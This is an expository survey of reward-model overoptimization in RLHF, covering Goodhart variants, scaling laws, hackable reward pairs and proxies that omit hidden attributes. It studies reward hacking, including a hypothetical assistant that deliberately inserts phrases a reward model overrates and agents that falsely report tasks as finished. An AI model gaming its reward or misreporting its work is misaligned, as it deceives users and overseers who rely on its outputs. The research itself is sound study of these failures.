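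Lang and colleagues need deterministic observations to prove that standard RLHF maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. If the same state can look different at different times, the algorithm receives choice probabilities averaged over those appearances, and inverting the sigmoid no longer recovers the average of the evaluator's expected returns. Even with random observations, though, any policy with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than another shows at least one of the two failures.

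They also assume a single evaluator with fixed values, which excludes disagreements like the one over the Pell Grant. And they assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, not directly on what the agent does. A log of commands roughly meets that condition, but a chat assistant's account of its own work does not, so the analysis leaves out agents that simply tell the user a task is finished when it isn't.

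## How a proxy fails under optimization

### An evaluator that cannot be wrong

In Lang and colleagues' model, all the error comes from the evaluator rather than the reward model. Gao and colleagues studied the opposite case in 2022, in an experiment that much later work builds on. They replaced the human evaluators with a large reward model, called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. This rules out evaluator error, so any decline in quality must come from proxy error.

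The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of these labels for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized an assistant with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

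One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100 samples, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, but the experiment treats the gold model's score as correct. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as labelers choosing an answer that only appears to do what they asked.

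### The fitted curves

Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a regular pattern. The gold score rises at first and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let $R$ be the average gold score, measured from the starting model's average and in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit well:

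$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The first is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning. In both, α sets the initial gain and β how strongly the curve bends down. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, chosen for illustration rather than fitted, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, with a gain of 0.8 standard deviations. Reaching that peak takes the best of about 147 samples. The gain would vanish at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. With a better proxy that had half the β, the gold score would peak at 16 nats with twice the gain.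 For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of optimization, because its slope there is infinite. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and β changed smoothly enough to predict the peak for a given size. Training on more comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance.

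A 6-billion-parameter assistant started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This suggests that where the gold score peaks depends mostly on the reward model, though a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence.

### Four ways for a correlation to break

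A reward model is useful because its scores correlate with quality on the outputs evaluators compared. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can destroy such a correlation.

In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that outputs with a proxy score of $c$ then have an average gold score of

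$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score, half of any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the gold score. The gold score rises less than the proxy but never falls, so this kind of noise can't explain the downturn. Rare but enormous errors are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful.

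Extremal failures occur when selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any that evaluators compared. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT models. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behavior can change sharply and with little warning.

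Length can also mislead when none of the outputs are unusual. If longer answers in the data were better only because informative answers tend to be long, rewarding length produces padding. This is the causal variant, in which acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal.

The adversarial variant requires an agent that has its own goals and exploits the proxy. For example, an assistant might work out which phrases the reward model overrates and insert them deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

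"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the downturn, and so most of β, mainly to extremal failures. The proxy's score grows roughly in proportion to $d$, and the paper interprets the difference between its slope and α as the regressional part. If developers divide a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, collect new labels and fit a new reward model at each stage, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score is predicted to rise by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. New labels would thus repair the part of the failure that comes from unfamiliar outputs but not the part due to noise.

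Each of the four variants can also occur outside proxy error, because they describe how a measure fails, and evaluator ratings and reward-model scores are both measures. For example, an evaluator who takes length as a sign of effort makes the causal mistake before anyone fits a reward model.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

It would be useful to know in advance which proxies are safe to optimize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

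$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average returns under the two rewards. If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ looks like progress and makes things worse.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. The proxy gives 1 point per room. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy and the true values are an unhackable pair, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

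Even the safe case becomes hackable when randomized policies are allowed. Suppose the kitchen is worth 2 again. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 1 point from the proxy and 2 from the true reward. A robot that always cleans the attic, and the bedroom one time in ten, earns 1.1 from the proxy but only 1.15 from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomized policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same way or one gives every policy the same value. This is because average return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, though for any finite set of policies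 some non-trivial unhackable pairs exist.

Nearly every proxy is hackable by this standard, which limits the standard's practical use. A proxy counts as hackable if some improvement in it could lower the true reward, whether or not training would find that improvement, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is conservative. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and count optimization as reward hacking only when it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this less strict definition. The two definitions apply differently to Gao and colleagues' curves. In the best-of-n illustration above, the decline after 4 nats already shows that the pair is hackable, but reward hacking in the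 second sense begins only after 16 nats.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the typical rise and fall geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. The angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree.

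In a simple example with invented numbers, an assistant chooses how often to check its arithmetic, $x$, and how often to add a compliment, $y$, both between 0 and 1. The true reward is $2x - y$, the proxy is $2x + y$, and the assistant starts at $x = y = 0.5$. Moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest increases $x$ twice as quickly as $y$. When $x$ reaches 1, $y$ is 0.75 and the true reward has risen from 0.5 to 1.25. The assistant now checks its arithmetic every time, so only more compliments can raise the proxy. As $y$ goes from 0.75 to 1, the proxy rises from 2.75 to 3 and the true reward falls to 1.

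The same happens in larger problems. Away from the boundary, following the proxy raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path meets a face of the polytope, it must turn to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further turn carries the same risk, so a decline becomes more likely with more optimization, though a small angle reduces that likelihood.

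Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is with 30,400 data points from small grid worlds, trees and random decision processes. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They drew the rewards at random, so this rate doesn't carry over to language models, but it shows that a downturn is neither rare nor inevitable.

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. As the path turns, the proxy gains less per unit of movement. A designer who believes that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ should stop when this gain falls below sin θ times its initial value. In the example, the gain drops to 45% of its initial value at the boundary, so a designer who allows for an angle above about 27 degrees would stop there. The true angle is 53 degrees. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward,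 depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle and the actual one is usually more favorable.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods are subject to overoptimization even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 then judged the summaries against reference summaries.

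As the models moved away from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse as training continued. The smallest models declined soonest, and the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the form they had found for best-of-n.

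Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the model. These methods use the log of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities as its reward, and the data constrain only differences in reward between outputs that someone compared. Suppose evaluators split evenly between answers A and B and never saw answer C, and the starting model gives A and B equal probability. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the trained model also gives A and B equal probability, whether that is 50% each or almost nothing each with nearly all the probability on C. A conventional reward model can also overrate C, but with these methods the error directly changes the assistant's behavior.

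This evidence is harder to interpret than the gold-model experiment because people supplied the labels and GPT-4 judged the results. Some of the decline could reflect differences between GPT-4's judgments and the labelers'. Gao and colleagues used one model for both labeling and judging, so they could attribute all of the decline to proxy error.

### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. The achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the starting model that developers allow.

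They derive this from a simple model of selection. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ (a number here, not the sigmoid function). A prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$, which represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The evaluator compares $M$ pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards. Any policy that uses the results and stays within the budget then has an average gain Δ over the starting model of at most

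$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Each term in the minimum is derived separately. The first comes from a limit on how far a policy can move from the starting model. That model chooses without regard to reward, so shifting a policy's probability toward high rewards increases its divergence from the model. An inequality from information theory gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

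The second argument is based on the number of responses the evaluator has compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. For any other response, the best guess is still the average reward, so choosing it gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ random draws from a normal distribution. The expected maximum grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

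Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound when the budget and dataset are large. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses reveals their full order, and the policy can then choose the best of a random subset whose size fits the budget. This method also works with noisy Bradley–Terry labels, given enough of them.

The law describes how gold reward rises and levels off, but not how it then falls. The proxy in this construction scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Its average score for any policy is therefore correct, and optimizing it further leads to a plateau, never a decline. The decline occurs because real reward models overrate some responses that they have little data on.

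Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label responses from a 4-billion-parameter assistant to 1,000 real user prompts. They fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score for each dataset size.

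For the smallest proxy, the predicted form, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores across ten dataset sizes. Lines in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained 80.3% and 57.1%. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the predicted form. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, the predicted form did significantly better, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. This fell to about 95% or 96% when random noise changed a third of the labels. The results were similar when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning. The gold scores were not normally distributed, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not fully met. However, the dataset grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the fits don't show the effect of adding more comparisons on the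 same prompts.

The law implies that developers should increase the budget $K$ in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, where $K$ is close to $\log n - 1$, the number of samples can therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The benefit from extra labels is small, though. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The rule also gives only a growth rate, not a specific value of $K$, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, and the reported fits concern the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs.

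$M$ counts labels from the same evaluator working under the same conditions. In the experiments, these labels are evidence about the gold model's scores. Human labels would be evidence about the evaluator reward. Suppose that part of a response's target reward depends on a fact evaluators can't see and is unrelated to anything they can see. However many comparisons they make, the best estimate of that part is still its average, as it would be with no comparisons. Selection therefore isn't expected to improve that part, and the effective $M$ for that fact is zero.

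### The exact limit for a given reward

The square-root law bounds the gain for normally distributed rewards. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for any distribution. If π maximizes the usual objective with reward $r$ and penalty τ, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \tau \big( D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \big).$$

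The sum in parentheses is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the divergences between two models in both directions. In Liu and colleagues' formula for the best model, the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities is $r/\tau$ minus a constant. Averaging this logarithm over the new model's outputs gives the first divergence, and averaging it over the old model's outputs gives minus the second. Subtracting the second average from the first removes the constant and gives the formula containing this sum.

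Monteiro Paes and colleagues present this as a correction to the square-root rule, but the two agree when rewards are normally distributed. Each divergence is then $\sigma^2/2\tau^2$, so the gain is $\sigma^2/\tau$, which equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. They differ for other rewards, such as a test that an answer either passes or fails. If the starting model passes 10% of the time, the gain can't exceed 0.9, and 2.3 nats are enough to reach it.

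Developers can estimate the limit before training from the starting model's outputs and their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a summarization task and a safety task, usually with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence they tested. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each output against others for the same prompt, fell well short. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n.

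The limit applies to whichever reward developers optimize, so a model can reach the limit and still perform badly. When the optimized reward is a proxy, the loss relative to training on the gold reward depends on $\exp(\text{error}/\tau)$, the same factor that affects an output's probability. A weaker penalty therefore tends to increase this loss.

### Errors that do no harm

The size of proxy error doesn't determine how much damage it does. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze which outputs gain probability during reinforcement learning and find that some errors are harmless and others even speed up learning. In the simplest version of their model, each output has an adjustable number that sets its probability, called a logit, and training changes it at the rate

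$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its training reward and $V$ the current average reward.

An output that scores below average loses probability. If its true reward is also low, it makes little difference whether the reward model scores it at −0.5 or −1. Errors on very improbable outputs also do little harm, because the factor $\pi(y)$ keeps their influence small. But the guarantee for such outputs weakens during training, since the probability that counts as negligible in Shang and colleagues' theorem shrinks exponentially with training time. The guarantee also doesn't cover best-of-n. With 1,000 samples, best-of-n has a 63% chance of drawing a one-in-a-thousand output, and it will choose that output if the reward model scores it highest.

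The proxy errors that help learning involve mediocre outputs. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. Suppose the starting model produces the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is −0.62, and the mediocre output's logit grows about 17 times as fast as the best one's. The model soon produces the mediocre output almost always, and as the average reward approaches 0.8, the training signal becomes too weak to improve the model quickly. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1 prevents this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. By the same logic, a bad output that is common at the start and wrongly receives a middling score can delay learning, even if the best output still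 scores highest.

The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler model than a neural network, but Shang and colleagues also tested the consequences on language models. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons it ranks correctly. Shang and colleagues changed this measure to ignore wrong rankings in which the worse outputs score below the assistant's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the gold standard. The revised measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so neither measure reliably predicts how a reward model will perform under optimization.

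In a second experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to follow two formatting instructions at once. When it initially followed one far more often than the other, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easier one, while giving credit only for following both taught it both. When the two were equally easy at first, both reward schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including some cases where one instruction was much easier but half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

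## How missing information and optimization combine

### When an unseen attribute does harm

Selection doesn't improve an attribute unrelated to anything evaluators can see, but it can still improve outputs overall. A small example shows what must change for selection to do harm.

Let the value of an answer be

$$V = A + H,$$

where the evaluator sees $A$, such as how convincing the evidence looks, but not $H$, such as whether the evidence is real. Suppose that across the starting model's answers, $A$ and $H$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Draw 100 answers and keep the one with the highest $A$. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, and $H$ still averages zero, so selection raises $V$ by about 2.51. An evaluator who also saw $H$ could select on $V$ itself. Its standard deviation is √2, so the gain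 would be 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

Next, suppose a reward model reproduces the evaluator's ratings with independent errors, also standard normal. The top score among 100 answers now averages 3.55, but half of that is error, so $V$ rises by only about 1.77. Together, the evaluator's ignorance and the reward model's noise halve the possible gain, but they do not make $V$ decline. More selection would still help, and choosing from 10,000 answers would raise the gain to about 2.72.

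Now suppose that the answers with the most convincing evidence are the most likely to contain invented evidence, so that $H$ equals $-1.5A$ plus independent standard normal noise. Then $V$ is $-0.5A$ plus noise. Selecting the answer with the highest $A$ out of 100 raises $A$ by 2.51, as before, but lowers $H$ by 3.76, so $V$ falls by about 1.25. A developer who looked only at the score would see no difference between the two cases. In general, if $H$ falls by $k$ for each unit increase in $A$, selection changes $V$ by $2.51(1-k)$, so it lowers $V$ only when $k$ is greater than 1.

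The same method gives the average change in $V$ for each combination of evaluator and reward model.

| Score used to pick the best of 100 | $H$ independent of $A$ | $H = -1.5A$ + noise |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ plus reward-model error | 1.77 | −0.89 |
| $A$ | 2.51 | −1.25 |
| $V$ plus reward-model error | 2.90 | 2.09 |
| $V$ | 3.55 | 2.80 |

The value of a more accurate reward model depends on what its evaluators can see. When $H$ is independent, telling the evaluator about $H$ and improving the reward model both help. When $H$ falls as $A$ rises, improving the reward model without telling the evaluator about $H$ makes the outcome worse, because the reward model's errors had been weakening selection for a harmful attribute. Once the evaluator knows $H$, removing the same errors adds 0.71.

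In this example, $V$ drops from the start instead of showing the usual rise and fall. Even with only 10 answers to choose from, the highest-scoring one has a $V$ about 0.77 below average. $V$ would rise and then fall only if the trade-off between what evaluators see and what they don't got worse as optimization continued.

### Attributes that compete for resources

Limited resources can produce such a trade-off. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who values $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of them. True utility $U$ increases with every attribute, and the proxy increases with every attribute it includes. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with every attribute, limits which states $s$ are possible. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

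Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being very hard, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

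Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 3, diversity and well-being each start at 6, and none can go below zero. These starting values are invented. Utility starts at 18. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a utility of 20, and the robot may pass through it while improving the proxy. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero. At that point, the proxy has risen from 6 to about 14.1, while utility has fallen from 18 to about 14.1.

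Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem explains the zeros. If optimizing the proxy settles on some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the robot could not yet have reached the proxy's maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be bad, since the omitted attributes might not be worth the resources they require.

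Their main theorem gives a condition under which it is bad. Take any level of utility $u$ and consider the states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and have a utility of at least $u$. The condition is that this set is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every $u$. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is equivalent to the following guarantee. For every $u$, every proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute, there is some threshold such that, if the attribute's lowest possible value is below it, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or less. (If the proxy never settles at a maximum, the guarantee is weaker, because utility may recover between its low points.)

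If an omitted attribute can get bad enough, the loss can be arbitrarily large, whatever algorithm the robot uses. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the condition holds. As an attribute grows, each additional unit adds less utility for the resources it uses, until adding more is no longer worthwhile.

The result also shows why the relation between $A$ and $H$ in the starting model's outputs can be a poor guide. While resources remain unused, the robot can improve revenue without affecting well-being, so the two look independent. They conflict only once the resources run out. If the robot could keep every omitted attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy would rise only when true utility did.

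### When a proxy leaves things worse than before

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for the harm. Neth's example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can go below zero. Utility is $x + y$, and a state is possible only if

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best state has both features at about 3.32, which gives a utility of 6.64. If only happiness can be measured and the proxy is $x$, optimization ends with $y = 0$ and $x = \log_2 19$, or about 4.25. Utility then falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting state is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is (2, 2).

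Utility can rise and then fall in both cases. If the optimizer leaves beauty unchanged until it runs out of resources, utility rises from 6 to about 6.58 on one path and from 4 to 6 on the other, then falls to 4.25 on both. Laidlaw and colleagues' standard compares the result with the starting point, so only the first path, which ends lower than it started, is reward hacking.

Compactness holds in this example wherever the process starts, so it can't be used to tell which starting point leads to a loss and which to a gain. Neth finds it too weak in this respect. The theorem guarantees a loss only when an omitted feature can fall far enough, and here beauty can't because its minimum is zero. If beauty could fall to −1, optimization would end at a utility of about 3.29, which is worse than either starting point.

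Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest value. If utility can't fall below some level, then for any $u$ under that level the set in the condition includes every state with $C(s) \le 0$, and that set is unbounded below. Neth applies the sigmoid function to $x + y$, which keeps utility between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The best state and the endpoint of proxy optimization stay the same, but compactness no longer holds. This case isn't unusual, since many quality ratings have a lowest score.

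Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance** holds if, in every possible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance** holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Given the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that optimizing the proxy doesn't lead to the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it leads to a state worse than the starting one. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting state, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Neither condition depends on the scale of utility, which is an advantage when the rewards involved have no common unit. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank.

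Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best state minus the utility of the state that maximizes the proxy, or about 2.40 in the example. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of that final state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Ideal proxy loss is also the most utility the designer could reasonably give up to learn the true utility function and optimize it instead.

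Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to explain. The first theorem puts the omitted feature at its minimum, and the condition adds that every such state is worse than the start, so the conclusion follows in one step. But the condition is more practical for developers than compactness, because they can ask whether something evaluators can't see is reasonably good now, and whether losing it entirely would outweigh any improvement evaluators can see. For an assistant whose sources are mostly real, the answer to both is plausibly yes.

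These results describe where optimization ends but not how fast it gets there. Training with a KL penalty normally stops far short of the proxy's maximum, so the omitted attributes need not be near their minimums. The model also assumes that the proxy always increases with each feature it includes, but a reward model can reverse direction on unfamiliar outputs, as when it overrates rare tokens.

### Are these one problem or two?

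A proxy can omit an attribute because evaluators couldn't see it, or because they saw it but the reward model failed to learn that they cared about it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply equally to both cases, which might suggest that missing information and proxy failure are the same problem. There is an argument for this from either side.

Viewed one way, every information problem is a proxy problem. The evaluator reports an impression of how good the answer is, and that impression is a proxy for the answer's actual quality. Optimization can break the link between the two even if the reward model copies the impression perfectly. Lang and colleagues' $J_{\text{obs}}$ is a proxy in this sense.

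The evaluators' impression is accurately described as a proxy, but that description doesn't identify what to repair. Only better information improves this proxy. Suppose developers respond as they would to a flawed reward model, with more comparisons and a larger model, until the training reward matches the evaluators' ratings exactly. In the best-of-100 example where $H$ falls with $A$, this lowers the result from −0.89 to −1.25. Telling the evaluators about $H$ and leaving the reward model's errors in place raises it from −0.89 to 2.09.

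Every proxy problem is also a case of missing information. If a judge knew everything and could rate every output, developers wouldn't need a reward model. They fit one because they don't know how evaluators would rate outputs they haven't seen. When the reward model misjudges an unfamiliar output, the developers are missing information about how evaluators would rate it.

Overoptimization also involves missing information, but the learning algorithm lacks information about the evaluator, whereas in the other kind of failure the evaluator lacks information about the output. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score fell even though the gold model's judgment was correct by definition. Giving the evaluator more information could not have helped, but collecting more of its judgments could have. The imagined perfect judge removes both problems because it improves the judgments and applies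 them to more outputs.

We can therefore still distinguish the two causes by which change would remove the failure. Missing information is a cause if the failure would disappear once evaluators had the relevant facts, with the fitting procedure and amount of optimization unchanged. Proxy error is a cause if the failure would disappear once the training reward matched the ratings of the same uninformed evaluators. Some systems need both changes.

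Reducing optimization limits the harm from either missing information or proxy overoptimization, so an improvement doesn't show which one caused the failure. In the example where $V$ falls by 1.25, not selecting at all restores $V$ to its average of zero. This doesn't show that optimization was the only cause, because an informed evaluator could gain 2.80 with the original amount of selection.

Limiting optimization can also require information. Neth considers a strategy of optimizing a proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stopping to look for a better proxy. The designer needn't measure utility exactly but must be able to tell whether it is rising or falling. This is hard if the damage is hidden, delayed, or could have other causes.

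Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the designer regularly change which attributes the proxy includes. If the proxy always consists of the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, and the others stay constant, utility converges to its maximum. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every attribute and know how much each matters. A designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. The broader idea of replacing a proxy once it starts to fail is still sensible, and Neth endorses it.

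### Distortion and risk in performance pay

Economists had a similar debate about how to pay people. The economist George Baker distinguished two faults in a performance measure. A measure is distorted if it rewards the wrong actions, and it is risky if chance events affect it. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out Baker's argument with a model of a worker who has two tasks. If the worker puts effort $a_1$ and $a_2$ into them, the value to the employer, $y$, and the measured performance, $p$, are

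$$y = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad p = g_1 a_1 + g_2 a_2 + \varphi,$$

where ε and φ are chance influences. The worker receives a salary plus a bonus of $b$ per unit of $p$, and the effort costs the worker $\tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2$. The worker raises each effort until another unit would cost more than it earns, which happens at $a_1 = g_1 b$ and $a_2 = g_2 b$. The bonus rate that gives the largest total surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, is

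$$b^* = \frac{f_1 g_1 + f_2 g_2}{g_1^2 + g_2^2} = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta.$$

The angle θ between the vectors $f = (f_1, f_2)$ and $g = (g_1, g_2)$ measures distortion. The bonus rewards exactly the mix of effort the employer wants if they point in the same direction, and creates no value if they are at right angles.

Risk enters when the worker dislikes uncertain pay. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, derive a bonus rate in which a separate term for risk appears in the denominator:

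$$b^* = \frac{|f|\,|g|\cos\theta}{|g|^2 + r\sigma^2},$$

where $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the uncertain part of the measure. Either fault calls for a smaller bonus, so a low bonus rate doesn't reveal which fault the employer was worried about.

Baker's separation implies that a measure should be judged by the actions it encourages, not by how strongly it correlates with value. Gibbons gives the example of a division's earnings and the firm's stock price. The two may correlate well because the business cycle moves both, but earnings leave out the benefits of long-term work, so a manager paid on earnings will neglect that work. It is also easy to mistake a strong correlation with value for evidence that a reward model is good.

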